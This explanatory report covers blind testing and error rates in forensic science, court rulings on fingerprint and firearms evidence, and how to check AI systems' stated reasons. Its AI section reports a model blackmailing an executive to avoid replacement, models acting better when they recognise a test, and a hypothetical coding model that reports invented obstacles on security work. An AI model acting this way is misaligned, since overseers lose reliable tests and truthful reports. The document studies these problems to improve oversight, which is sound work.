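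similarity = sum of (dᵢ × rᵢ) ÷ (√(sum of dᵢ²) × √(sum of rᵢ²))

Here dᵢ is the contribution of component i to deciding, and rᵢ is its contribution to reporting. If three components contribute 3, 1 and 0 to deciding and 6, 2 and 0 to reporting, the similarity is 1, because the proportions are the same. If only the third contributes to reporting, the similarity is 0.

Across 32 pairs, the average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The 95% range for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. Nobody had to read the reports to calculate these figures, so the method could in principle apply to claims that no one can check against behaviour.

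The contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the adapters. They ranked an adapter's parts by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share. This is reasonably direct evidence that these models' choices and reports depend on shared components.

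The result is weaker evidence for a general test of grounding, because all 32 faithful models share one underlying version and all 32 unfaithful models share another. Any other difference between those two versions could have contributed to the gap. The researchers avoided this problem by also measuring similarity for 100 characters within the early version alone. Characters with more faithful reports had higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20, and its 95% interval extended almost to zero.

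The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues consider high similarity good evidence of faithfulness but don't consider low similarity strong evidence against it. A faithful model with a low score may be what they call a correct confabulator, whose reports happen to be true but don't come from the process those reports describe.

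The setting is also very simple, with preferences that are sums of five weighted attributes. The researchers studied small adapters, not full models, and most tests used the Qwen3 family. When they repeated part of the work on Google's Gemma 4, only the larger of two models learned to report faithfully. Its preferences were again stored in earlier layers, but its reports didn't lag behind its choices. In a single run of Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on for the tests, the early dip in faithfulness mostly disappeared. The delay may therefore be specific to one model that answers without written reasoning. Nobody yet knows whether the similarity measure would work for a real lending or triage system.

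### Reading internal activity as text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in ordinary language. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

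Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its output, including its written reasoning, didn't mention one.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. A description is itself an account stated by another model, so it needs testing too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. They also gave AI agents a deliberately misaligned model and asked them to find the fault. Agents given the descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the fault.

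On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a poorer record of how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's.

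Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier than explaining it completely, and Anthropic already runs monitors that build on such translation tools. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

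## Blind tests and observation of ordinary work

The participants in nearly all the forensic studies described so far knew that researchers would check their answers. In the FBI/Ames study, American rules on human research subjects required Monson and colleagues to tell them.

People often work differently when they know someone is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, the rate at which hospital staff cleaned their hands when required was 24 percentage points higher under open observation than under covert observation. An examiner who knows she is being tested might work more carefully, so her error rate on the test would be lower than in her ordinary work. She might also call more pairs inconclusive to keep mistakes off her record.

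Declared tests may also be too easy. Accredited laboratories have to test their staff, usually with declared tests from an outside company. Gardner, Kelley and Pan (2019), in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, found that the fingerprint tests use high-quality prints and that test takers think they are relatively easy.

### Slipping mock cases into the workload

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does most of its work for the city's police, began testing its examiners in 2015 by mixing mock cases into their casework. Examiners know that some of their cases are mock cases, but not which ones. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe how the laboratory's quality staff prepare the mock cases in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*.

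For a fingerprint case, a staff volunteer touches a clean surface, sometimes twisting the fingers to distort the print. The quality staff dust the print, lift it with tape and stick it to a police card with an invented address and a sketch of where an officer supposedly found it. The volunteer's reference prints are already in the local fingerprint database under a false name. The invented crime is always a nonviolent or property crime, because examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database, and the state and federal databases hold the volunteers' prints under their real names.

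Several police officers let the quality staff request work in their names. The staff then warn the officer about the request, because an examiner might phone with a question and an unwarned officer might say that no such case exists.

By the end of 2018, the laboratory's analysts had completed 901 mock cases of all kinds and recognized 51 of them as tests. They recognized 1 of 107 fingerprint comparison cases and 3 of 25 firearms cases. Some had noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing with their non-dominant hand. One firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that the case was a test, although she had never examined that gun.

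An analyst who spots a mock case gets a gift card, and one who wrongly reports a real case as a test pays a dollar. The count of 51 includes only the cases that analysts reported, and an analyst with a vague suspicion may not have reported it.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute measured suspicion more carefully. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Dutch police sent the institute 21 mock cases involving fired cartridge cases. After every case, real or mock, examiners recorded on a questionnaire whether they thought it was a test. They recognised 3 of the 21 mock cases and wrongly suspected 8 of 779 real ones, so only 3 of their 11 suspicions were correct. Examiners firmly believed that seven of the mock cases were real. All seven had supposedly come from Caribbean islands, which examiners thought an unlikely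 source of tests.

The Dutch examiners reached 53 conclusions on the mock cases, and none was misleading. The researchers had announced the study in advance, so they couldn't quietly drop it if the results were embarrassing.

### Houston's firearms results

Houston's firearms examiners completed 51 mock cases between December 2015 and June 2021. According to Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, they made no false identifications and no false exclusions. But they often reached no conclusion:

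| | Mated comparisons | Called inconclusive | Nonmated comparisons | Called inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 192 | 57% | 72 | 82% |
| Cartridge cases | 194 | 5% | 71 | 66% |

Neuman and colleagues report an overall inconclusive rate of 40.3%. Their denominator includes 29 fragments and other items that nobody could have compared. Without those, the rate is 42.5%.

Even with no false identifications in 143 nonmated comparisons, the true rate could be about 2%, or higher if errors tend to occur together in the same case. At Houston's pace, it would take more than 11 years to collect the 300 nonmated comparisons that could show a rate below 1%.

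The results also reflect the laboratory's procedure more than any one examiner's performance, because two examiners had to agree on every conclusion. The firearms section's own managers made the test evidence and decided whether each inconclusive result was acceptable. They had good reason to expect many inconclusive results, since they deliberately chose difficult items, but an outside judge would have been more convincing.

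### A test of the database as well as the examiner

*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 prints from 144 of Houston's mock fingerprint cases. Examiners made no false positive errors, but they reported no association for 41% of the prints even though the true source was in the database.

Most of those misses weren't the examiners' fault. When an examiner searches the database, software lists the exemplars that look most similar, and she compares the latent print with those. The true source was in the database for 302 of the prints. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, a summary from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, reports that the source reached the top ten on the list only 41.7% of the time, or for about 126 prints. Gardner and colleagues found only two occasions on which the source was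 on the list and the examiner missed it.

Examiners found the right person about 98% of the time when the software offered them the right exemplar, but the laboratory as a whole found the right person for only about 41% of the prints whose source was in the database. A black-box study, which gives the examiner both prints, measures something like the 98% figure, while a detective who hears that a search found nothing needs to know the 41% figure.

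Mock cases revealed clerical faults too. In one drug case, a box was ticked to request a fingerprint examination of the packaging. Both the supervisor and the analyst missed the request, and the laboratory later added a third check. Hundl and colleagues still count all 901 mock cases as satisfactory, because they judge a drug case by whether the analyst reported the expected substance.

### Whether tests produce more inconclusives

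In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022), 79 examiners estimated how often they reach each conclusion in casework. Their median estimate for inconclusives was 20%, while the rate in declared studies has sometimes exceeded 50%.

Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist, later worked with the Houston laboratory to compare mock cases that examiners had recognised as tests with those they hadn't. He and his colleagues published the results in *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025). Examiners who realised that a case was a test were 43.5% more likely to call a comparison inconclusive, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). Scurich calls this direct proof that examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. Itiel Dror wrote that the data refute the whole enterprise of black-box studies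 as conducted so far.

These data don't support so strong a conclusion. Only three of the 11 examiners spotted a test, and those three may call more comparisons inconclusive in general. The mock cases they spotted may also have differed from the others, for example by containing poorer bullets. Max Guyll, who led one of the cartridge-case studies, told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions, and the journal's editor said the journal had opened an investigation after concerns about the paper. Peter Stout, who runs the Houston laboratory, thinks something does change when examiners know they are being tested, but accepts that the results might not generalise.

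The gap between inconclusive rates of 20% in casework and more than 50% in studies isn't good evidence of a Hawthorne effect either, because the mix of mated and nonmated pairs differs. Houston's examiners called 31% of mated comparisons inconclusive and 74% of nonmated ones. At those rates, examiners would call 60% of comparisons inconclusive in a test where a third of the pairs were mated, as in the FBI/Ames study, and 40% in a test where four-fifths were mated.

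Laboratory rules also affect how often examiners report inconclusives. In the survey, examiners whose laboratories don't let them exclude guns of the same general type reported a median of 40% inconclusives, compared with 20% for the rest. Houston's inconclusive rate in blind tests is about twice the survey's casework figure, although examiners mostly didn't know they were taking a test.

A better experiment would send the same mock cases to many laboratories and tell only a random half of the examiners that the cases are tests. Until someone runs it, the most reasonable interpretation is that examiners are probably somewhat more cautious when they know they are being tested, though we don't know by how much.

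### What ordinary casework can reveal

Laboratories can also study real cases, where nobody knows the right answers but researchers can still look for disagreement. In 2018, the share of database searches in which individual Houston fingerprint examiners reported a possible match ranged from 13.3% to 27.1%, according to CSAFE's *Shining a Light on Black Box Studies* (2022). Some of that difference may come from the cases they received.

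When a second firearms examiner at the Houston laboratory checks a case, they can normally see the first examiner's conclusion, but the laboratory hides it in about one case a month. In eight of the first 40 such cases, the two examiners initially disagreed. By contrast, 95% of the firearms examiners in the survey by Scurich and colleagues said that the people who check their work rarely or never disagree with them. Houston's managers chose the blind cases and may have picked difficult ones. Even so, the difference suggests that ordinary verification reveals fewer disagreements than it could.

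### Cost, realism and small laboratories

Most American laboratories don't run blind tests. A 2014 study found that only 10% did. Robin Mejia, Maria Cuellar and Jeff Salyards brought laboratory managers and researchers together to find out why, and CSAFE lists their objections and proposed solutions.

The obvious objection to blind tests is their cost, which is mostly labour. Hundl and colleagues think a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. Most of the materials are cheap. In 2018, Houston spent $20 on supplies for mock fingerprint cases, compared with $6,060 on declared fingerprint tests from outside. Only toxicology was expensive, at almost $29,000, because the laboratory buys blood with known alcohol levels.

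That is a serious obstacle for a small laboratory, and more than two-thirds of American laboratories have fewer than 24 employees. A small laboratory would also learn very little from its own tests. Houston's target is about 5% of monthly casework, or one mock firearms case a month, so a laboratory a tenth of the size would run roughly one a year. Mejia and her colleagues suggest that laboratories share a bank of test evidence and buy materials together. This would cut costs, and laboratories that also combined their results could estimate error rates that none could estimate alone.

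Realistic mock evidence is hard to make. Stout told Undark that his staff are still trying to make bullets that look as if they have gone through a person and hit a wall. Examiners recognised guns from the laboratory's own collection, so the police began supplying guns that they had planned to destroy. Someone also has to keep mock evidence out of national databases and make sure that nobody acts on the results.

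The managers also objected on cultural grounds that blind testing challenges the myth that examiners are always right. But an examiner can have a clean record without that myth, and she has a better answer for a defence lawyer if she has passed blind tests than if she has passed only tests she knew about.

### AI systems that recognise a test

A bank can test its lending model blind by copying an old application, changing the name and putting it in the queue, without having to forge a police card. But the copy has to look real to the model, and models have become good at telling tests from real use.

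In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use. They asked models how likely each was to come from an evaluation. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen evaluation than to a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

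Recognising a test when asked is different from acting on that recognition. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models a fictional office job in which the model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. In one version, they instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

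This comparison has the same weakness as Scurich's, because the researchers didn't decide which runs fell into which group. Something else that made a run more likely to end in blackmail might also have made the model more likely to state that the situation was real. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by intervening on the written reasoning of OpenAI models. The models took covert actions less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test and more often when it didn't. This is much better evidence that recognition itself changes behaviour.

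These models are old now, and the exact rates won't hold for their successors, but the problem remains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity can represent a situation as a test when its output doesn't mention one. Counting how often a model mentions a test therefore misses some cases, just as Houston's count misses suspicions that analysts kept to themselves.

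Recognizing a test seems to affect examiners and models differently. Examiners may become more reluctant to commit to a conclusion and so look less useful than they are, while the models in these experiments behaved better and so look safer than they are.

### Checking a system in use

Even a test that a model can't recognise covers only the situations its designers thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some of the company's staff a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

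An organisation that uses an AI system can check it in three ways without any help from the developer.

It can add cases with known answers to the workload. A hospital might put invented patients into its triage system, after making sure that no ambulance will go out for them. The details need as much care as Houston's handwriting, since a round-numbered temperature or a perfectly typed history may reveal that the patient is invented. Altered copies of past cases should look more natural than cases written from scratch.

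An organisation can also have people review a random sample of real decisions. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of decisions. Reviewers who overlook half the faults need to review twice as many decisions for the same chance of finding one. The sample has to include decisions that an automatic monitor passed, because reviewing only those it flagged can't reveal what it misses.

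Finally, it can rerun its fixed set of test cases after every update. It should also add some fresh cases each time, in case the developer has trained the new version on the old ones.

### Invented obstacles

A system could also do some kinds of work badly without recognising any test. Suppose a software company's coding model does worse on security projects because it learned in training to avoid anything that resembles hacking. It takes on the work, but abandons working solutions and reports obstacles that don't exist.

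The company could measure this by giving the model pairs of tasks that need the same code, one presented as security work and the other as routine maintenance, and comparing the results.

An open refusal would do less harm, because the staff would know they needed another way to do the work. A false obstacle could lead them to give up on a method that works.

This model performs differently depending on what the work appears to be for, so a benchmark of ordinary programming problems would miss the fault even if its designers disguised the test well. Seeded cases have to cover the kinds of work people give the system, including work it might be trained to avoid.

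An invented obstacle is also a false stated reason for a poor result, but someone who read only the model's report would find it a plausible technical explanation. Evaluators can check it by trying the abandoned solution, or by giving another model the same task without the sensitive framing and seeing whether it reports the same obstacle.

### Stated reasons in tests and in use

The studies of AI systems' stated criteria mostly questioned the models openly and tested them on artificial problems. A model might state and follow a rule in such a test, but in real use give different reasons, or give the same reasons without following them. A blind test can distinguish between these possibilities.

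Suppose the bank gives its lending model 200 applications in an obvious test, and 190 of the decisions fit the model's stated 40% debt rule. The bank then seeds the same 200 applications, with new names, among those of real customers, and only 150 decisions fit. The rule's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 75%. Because the applications are the same, a different mix of customers can't explain the fall. The bank should also run the obvious test twice, to see how much the decisions vary even when the test conditions stay the same.

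The bank should compare the reasons separately. If the model cites debt in 180 of the test decisions and 178 of the seeded ones, its explanations have barely changed although its behaviour has, and an auditor who read only the explanations would miss the change. If the model instead cites employment history in most of the seeded cases, the auditor can see from the explanations that something is different, and the bank can test whether employment history now predicts the decisions.

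Forensic laboratories could make the same comparison. Houston's firearms examiners must record their reason whenever they reach an inconclusive result, so the laboratory already has these reasons for its mock cases. If examiners cited damage to the bullets in mock cases but too little agreement when they judged the same bullets in a declared test, the laboratory would know that at least one explanation was incomplete.

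## How courts have used the examiner studies

A judge deciding whether a jury should hear an examiner's conclusion usually has the examiner's own testimony, some published studies, and a legal test for whether that evidence is good enough. She seldom has blind test results like Houston's.

### The legal test for expert evidence

For most of the twentieth century, American courts admitted scientific evidence if experts in the field generally accepted the method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check reliability for themselves. The National Institute of Justice lists the five factors that a judge may consider:

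- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how experts use it
- whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it

No single factor is decisive, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether the expert is right. The Supreme Court added in 1997 that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the opinion is too large. In 1999 it extended the test to experts who rely on skill and experience, so a firearms examiner can't avoid the test by saying the work isn't a science.

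The error rate and the controlling standards matter most for examiners. Black-box studies can provide an error rate, but they don't establish whether "sufficient agreement" counts as a standard.

In *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), an appeals court recommended that prosecutors try to show the testifying examiner's error rate, not that of the whole field. Few examiners have taken enough realistic tests for anyone to calculate their individual rates, so later courts have mostly used averages across examiners.

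Federal Rule of Evidence 702 contains the current test. A December 2023 amendment was meant to stop some judges from admitting weakly supported opinions on the theory that jurors could discount them. The side offering an expert must now show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including that it reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. The official note to the amendment says that forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and that judges should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. State courts have their own rules, though many follow *Daubert*.

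### Fingerprint rulings

An early limit on fingerprint testimony came in January 2002, when Judge Louis Pollak ruled in *United States v. Llera Plaza* that examiners could describe similarities between two prints but couldn't tell the jury that the prints came from the same finger. About nine weeks later, in March, he changed his mind after hearing witnesses and allowed identifications.

No black-box study existed yet, so Pollak relied partly on the FBI's internal proficiency tests, on which its examiners had made very few mistakes. A former Scotland Yard examiner testified that the tests were far too easy. Pollak accepted the criticism but saw no evidence that FBI examiners often made mistakes in practice. This reasoning was weak, because a wrong identification in casework may never come to light. Two years later, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield after mistakenly identifying a fingerprint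 as his. Pollak had also learned that police in England no longer required 16 matching points for an identification, which made the lack of a fixed threshold in the United States seem less strange.

The FBI's 2011 study gave prosecutors much better evidence, which they used almost immediately. Donny Love, on trial for bombing a federal courthouse in San Diego, asked the judge to exclude the fingerprint evidence. The judge refused and gave most weight to the study's false positive rate of 0.1%. In *United States v. McCluskey* (2013), a double-murder case, the court cited the study to show that researchers could test the method and had measured its error rate. The court considered the Mayfield mistake a good subject for cross-examination but not a reason to exclude the evidence.

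Study results can support a claim that examiners are reliable without defining how much similarity is sufficient, but only if the prints in the study are reasonably like the prints in the case. An overall error rate can't establish that.

The judge in *Love* correctly described the false positive rate as a share of the nonmated comparisons, whereas the National Institute of Justice's article wrongly describes it as one mistake in every 1,000 identifications.

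Unusually, the court in *United States v. Fell* (2016) cited white-box research as well as error rates. It treated work on how much information examiners need for an identification as further support for their accuracy. This is an odd use of the research, because the 2014 white-box study found that examiners often disagreed and often changed their markings after seeing the exemplar. Those findings would be more useful to a defence lawyer asking when the examiner had marked each point.

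In *State v. French Lee* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, according to Morgan Lewis' *NJ Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision on Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence* (2026). The order is not a finding that the evidence is unreliable. The firm represented the Innocence Project's litigation team, which had asked for a special adjudicator to help the trial court and for a model jury instruction.

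### What firearms examiners may tell a jury

Courts mostly accepted firearms identifications without difficulty until the National Research Council published critical reports in 2008 and 2009. PCAST's report followed in 2016. Legal scholars had called for limits for years, but Stuckey (2025) notes that courts have begun to listen only recently. The survey of earlier rulings by Fader (2023), in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, shows how the permitted wording changed:

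| Federal ruling | What the examiner could say |
|---|---|
| *Natson* (2007) | The gun matches, with 100% certainty |
| *Glynn* (2008) | The items more likely than not came from the same gun |
| *Willock* (2010) | The gun matches, with no mention of certainty |
| *Ashburn* (2015) | The gun matches, to a "reasonable degree of ballistics certainty" |
| *Medley* (2018) | The marks are consistent with the gun's marks |
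| *Shipp* (2019) | The gun can't be excluded as the source |

Judge Paul Grimm set the limits in both *Willock* and *Medley*, and reviewed the newer research between the two cases. Jurors cannot learn from any of these phrases how often examiners are right. Nobody has defined a "reasonable degree of ballistics certainty," although it sounds like a measurement.

Only a minority of courts imposed the stricter limits. In *United States v. Johnson* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld testimony that a bullet matched the defendant's pistol. In *United States v. Brown* (2020), another upheld testimony that cartridge cases from different places matched each other. Both courts acknowledged the criticisms of the field.

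The *Shipp* court, by contrast, called the "sufficient agreement" criterion circular. It pointed out that a hundred examiners could each have a different personal standard and all comply with the criterion.

Mosman (2020), in *United States of America v. Odell Tony Adams*, took this argument further. Police had matched a Taurus pistol to cartridge cases from a shooting at an Oregon nightclub. Mosman imagined an academy of art experts who X-ray and carbon-date paintings, publish in their own journal, and mistake a genuine work for a forgery only 2% of the time. After taking their measurements, they decide whether a painting is genuine by listening to an inner voice. In his view, their method isn't science, even though they may be very good at detecting forgeries.

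The firearms examiner in the case also couldn't explain which features had mattered to him, or what threshold the colleague who checked his work had used. Mosman let him describe limited observations but not declare a match.

Both courts misread the error rate. In an earlier Ames Laboratory study, from 2014, examiners made 22 false positives among 1,443 definite answers on nonmated cartridge cases, or 1 in 66. PCAST calculated that the true rate for such comparisons could be as high as 1 in 46. The *Shipp* court took this to mean that an examiner might declare a false match once in every 46 examinations, and Mosman suggested that one case in 46 could end in a wrongful conviction.

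But 1 in 46 is an upper bound, and a false positive can happen only when police have the wrong gun. If they have the right gun in nine cases out of ten, there would be a false match in at most about one case in 460. That is a tenth of the risk the judges described, though it is still serious when the charge is murder.

### How the Maryland majority read the data

Kobina Abruquah's roommate was shot dead in 2012. At Abruquah's second trial, a police firearms examiner, Scott McVeigh, testified that four bullets and a fragment had come from Abruquah's Taurus revolver. The trial judge had forbidden him to claim certainty but let him state the identification without qualification. In June 2023, the Supreme Court of Maryland ruled 4 to 3 that the judge should not have allowed the unqualified identification, and ordered a new trial.

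Fader, writing for the majority, accepted that false positives were rare in the studies and called this by far the best argument for admission, but he doubted that the rate would hold in casework. The FBI/Ames examiners identified 89.7% of mated bullet sets from Berettas but only 56.6% of those from Rugers, and the court had almost no information about where a Taurus revolver would fall, except that one of the State's experts called it "mid-level". Those percentages measure how often examiners recognised true matches. They show that the gun affects performance, but not that a false match is more likely with a Taurus, which the study did not include.

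The majority was also troubled by inconclusive answers. In one large closed-set study, examiners reached a conclusion on all but 8 of 10,455 bullets, while in the FBI/Ames study they called 65% of nonmated bullet sets inconclusive. Fader inferred that the choice to answer "inconclusive" must depend on something besides the marks on the bullets.

He then tried counting some inconclusives as errors. One of the three kinds of inconclusive in the FBI/Ames study means that the marks agree to some extent but not enough for an identification. If every such answer on nonmated bullets counted as an error, the false positive rate would rise from 0.7% to 10.1%. The higher figure is a useful warning about what could happen if examiners were bolder in casework than in a test, but it isn't an estimate of their error rate, because these examiners had considered an identification and decided against it.

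The repeatability results seem to have hurt the State's case most. Before the FBI/Ames report came out, McVeigh had testified that repeatability was "not in question". The report then showed that examiners often put the same bullets in a different category the second time.

Fader connected this inconsistency to the missing standard. According to the report, an examiner compares the marks with a threshold she has "unconsciously assigned for each examination". When the defence asked McVeigh for the smallest number of matching features he had ever relied on, he couldn't give one, and he wouldn't say whether it might be as low as two. The majority concluded that "sufficient agreement" had no guiding standard except the examiner's judgment.

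### "Consistent with"

The majority held that McVeigh could describe his examination and say whether the marks on the crime-scene bullets were consistent or inconsistent with those on bullets from the revolver, but couldn't say without qualification that the revolver had fired them.

AFTE objected that "consistent with" is vague enough to describe an inconclusive result. The objection is a good one. One of the dissents reprints the FBI/Ames data for bullet sets that the same examiner judged twice, and the first judgments show how much the phrase can hide:

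| Examiner's first answer | Mated sets (960) | Nonmated sets (1,855) | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 742 (77%) | 19 (1.0%) | about 75 |
| Inconclusive, with some agreement | 79 (8.2%) | 158 (8.5%) | about 1 |

An examiner could honestly describe the marks in both rows as "consistent". The first answer was 75 times as likely when the marks came from the gun as when they didn't, while the second was about equally likely either way and so was almost worthless as evidence. A juror who hears only "consistent" can't tell which answer the examiner means.

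The phrase does prevent an examiner from overclaiming, and the ratio of 75 applies only to the study's guns and ammunition. A more informative rule would let the examiner report an identification if she also told the jury how often examiners were right and wrong in the most similar test. Fader left some room for this by accepting that experts with better data might be able to say more about the degree of consistency.

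### The Maryland dissents

Justice Hotten, joined by Justice Eaves, thought the majority had taken over the jobs of the trial judge and the jury. Maryland's appeal courts are supposed to overturn a decision to admit expert testimony only for an abuse of discretion. The trial judge had held long hearings, considered every factor, and decided that the defence's criticisms affected how much weight the evidence deserved, a question for the jury.

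Justice Gould agreed and also reanalysed the data. He thought the majority was wrong to compare closed-set and open-set tests, because examiners in a closed-set test can work by elimination and so give fewer inconclusives. He was right, and this explains much of what puzzled the majority about the figures.

He argued that a jury that hears an identification needs to know how reliable definite answers are. Leaving out the inconclusives, as PCAST preferred, gives a false positive rate of 2.0% for bullets, below the 5% ceiling PCAST proposed. Examiners who repeated a comparison they had correctly called an identification reached the same answer 90% of the time. He didn't think courts should be troubled by changes between one kind of inconclusive and another.

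Gould's strongest evidence was that a second examiner looked at 19 of the false identifications and repeated none of them, calling 18 inconclusive and one an exclusion. But even if the 19 results are independent, they are consistent, by the 5% standard used for clean records, with a second examiner repeating up to 15% of such mistakes.

In the FBI/Ames study, second examiners didn't know the first examiner's conclusion, and they failed to repeat 15% of correct identifications. In McVeigh's laboratory, the reviewer sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions. James Hamby, another of the State's witnesses, had worked in the field for nearly 50 years and couldn't recall a case in which the second examiner reached a different conclusion. Fader took this contrast as a sign that the studies don't resemble casework. A simpler explanation is that reviewers seldom disagree with a conclusion they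 have already seen.

Gould also complained that the majority hadn't told trial judges how accurate or repeatable a method must be. The complaint is fair, because a laboratory that wanted to satisfy the Maryland court wouldn't know what result to aim for.

### The same gun in two Oregon courts

The defendant in Mosman's case, Odell Adams, was acquitted of the federal charge of possessing a gun illegally. Oregon then prosecuted him for the shooting. The state judge admitted the identification Mosman had excluded, although from different examiners. The jury convicted Adams of some charges and acquitted him of the most serious ones.

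In *State v. Adams* (Egan, 2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed the convictions. Under Oregon law the court reviews the validity of scientific evidence for itself, so unlike Maryland's court, it didn't have to defer to the trial judge.

The court objected mainly to the stated criterion. The two examiners had explained that agreement is sufficient when it exceeds the best agreement they have ever seen in a nonmatch and resembles the agreement between two test shots from the gun. Both comparisons depend on what one of the examiners called "personal identification criteria", which each examiner develops in training and doesn't have to write down.

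The second examiner had agreed with the first, but the court gave this little weight because the two might have applied different standards. Egan accepted that a method can be valid even if it involves some judgment. But the court thought this method had no objective criteria, so each examiner was doing something different.

This goes further than the Maryland ruling, and perhaps too far. Egan accepted that many examiners match bullets to guns better than chance, with a false positive rate of about 2% excluding inconclusives. If the results are good enough, it's not clear why examiners must also be able to write down their threshold. Fingerprint examiners don't have a numerical threshold either, and courts admit their identifications based on measured error rates. Egan also wrote that the FBI/Ames study had apparently never appeared in a journal, although Monson and colleagues had published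 its accuracy results in one.

The court's second reason was that error rates differ between examiners, so it couldn't be sure that the evidence deserved the trust jurors would place in it. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) quoted this reasoning in a later case. It is a stronger argument than the first, because an average error rate of 2% may describe very few of the examiners it was calculated from, and the jury hears from only one examiner.

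The ruling is about evidence that prosecutors present as science. In the case's laboratory report, "IDENTIFIED" appeared in bold capitals and its definition was in a footnote in smaller type. Egan noted that Oregon courts can sometimes admit an expert's practical observations if jurors will recognise them as such, but didn't decide whether firearms testimony could be admitted on that basis.

In 2025, the Oregon Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. A May 2026 brief published by the ACLU of Colorado (2026) still lists the review as allowed, with no ruling.

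### Other recent cases

Maryland's courts are still working out what *Abruquah* permits. In August 2025 an appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025). Prosecutors can therefore still use an examiner's testimony to connect two shootings, though only in weaker terms.

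In October 2025, the Supreme Court of Maryland agreed to hear *State v. King* (Maryland Appellate Blog, *October 2025 Maryland Certiorari Grant*, 2025). The question is whether *Abruquah* requires courts to exclude an identification from an earlier trial at which the State had no chance to defend the method's reliability.

Colorado's Supreme Court has also agreed to hear two murder cases about toolmark testimony, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Supreme Court accepts cases about reliability of gun-to-bullet matching*.

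### Can jurors weigh an identification?

Those who favour admitting identifications assume that the trial will expose weak evidence. A defence lawyer can cross-examine the examiner, call a statistician, or hire another examiner to look at the same bullets. Keeping the evidence out can also do harm, because an identification that is right far more often than chance can help convict a guilty person, and a finding that the bullet did not come from the suspect's gun can clear an innocent one. Gould pointed out that the majority's rule could stop a defendant's expert from testifying that somebody else's gun was the murder weapon.

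Cross-examination works fairly well on some of the problems. A lawyer can ask whether the study included the gun in the case, or whether the reviewer knew the first examiner's answer. It works badly on the threshold for declaring a match, because a lawyer can't show that an examiner departed from an unwritten standard. McVeigh, by all accounts an honest and careful witness, couldn't say how few matching features would have satisfied him.

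A defendant also can't usually obtain bullets from other guns in the same production run, which would be the best evidence that the match is false. The majority doubted that independent examiners are readily available to defendants, though Gould noted that AFTE publishes a list of experts who take private work.

Jurors depend on lawyers and experts for the figures too, and both sides get them wrong. Sease, Brumme and colleagues told the Iowa Supreme Court in a murder case that examiners fail to repeat their own conclusions between 21% and 70% of the time (*Brief of Amici Curiae Criminal Law Scholars, Scientists and Statisticians*, 2024). The 70% figure appears to come from comparisons between different examiners. The highest rate at which the FBI/Ames examiners disagreed with themselves was 38%.

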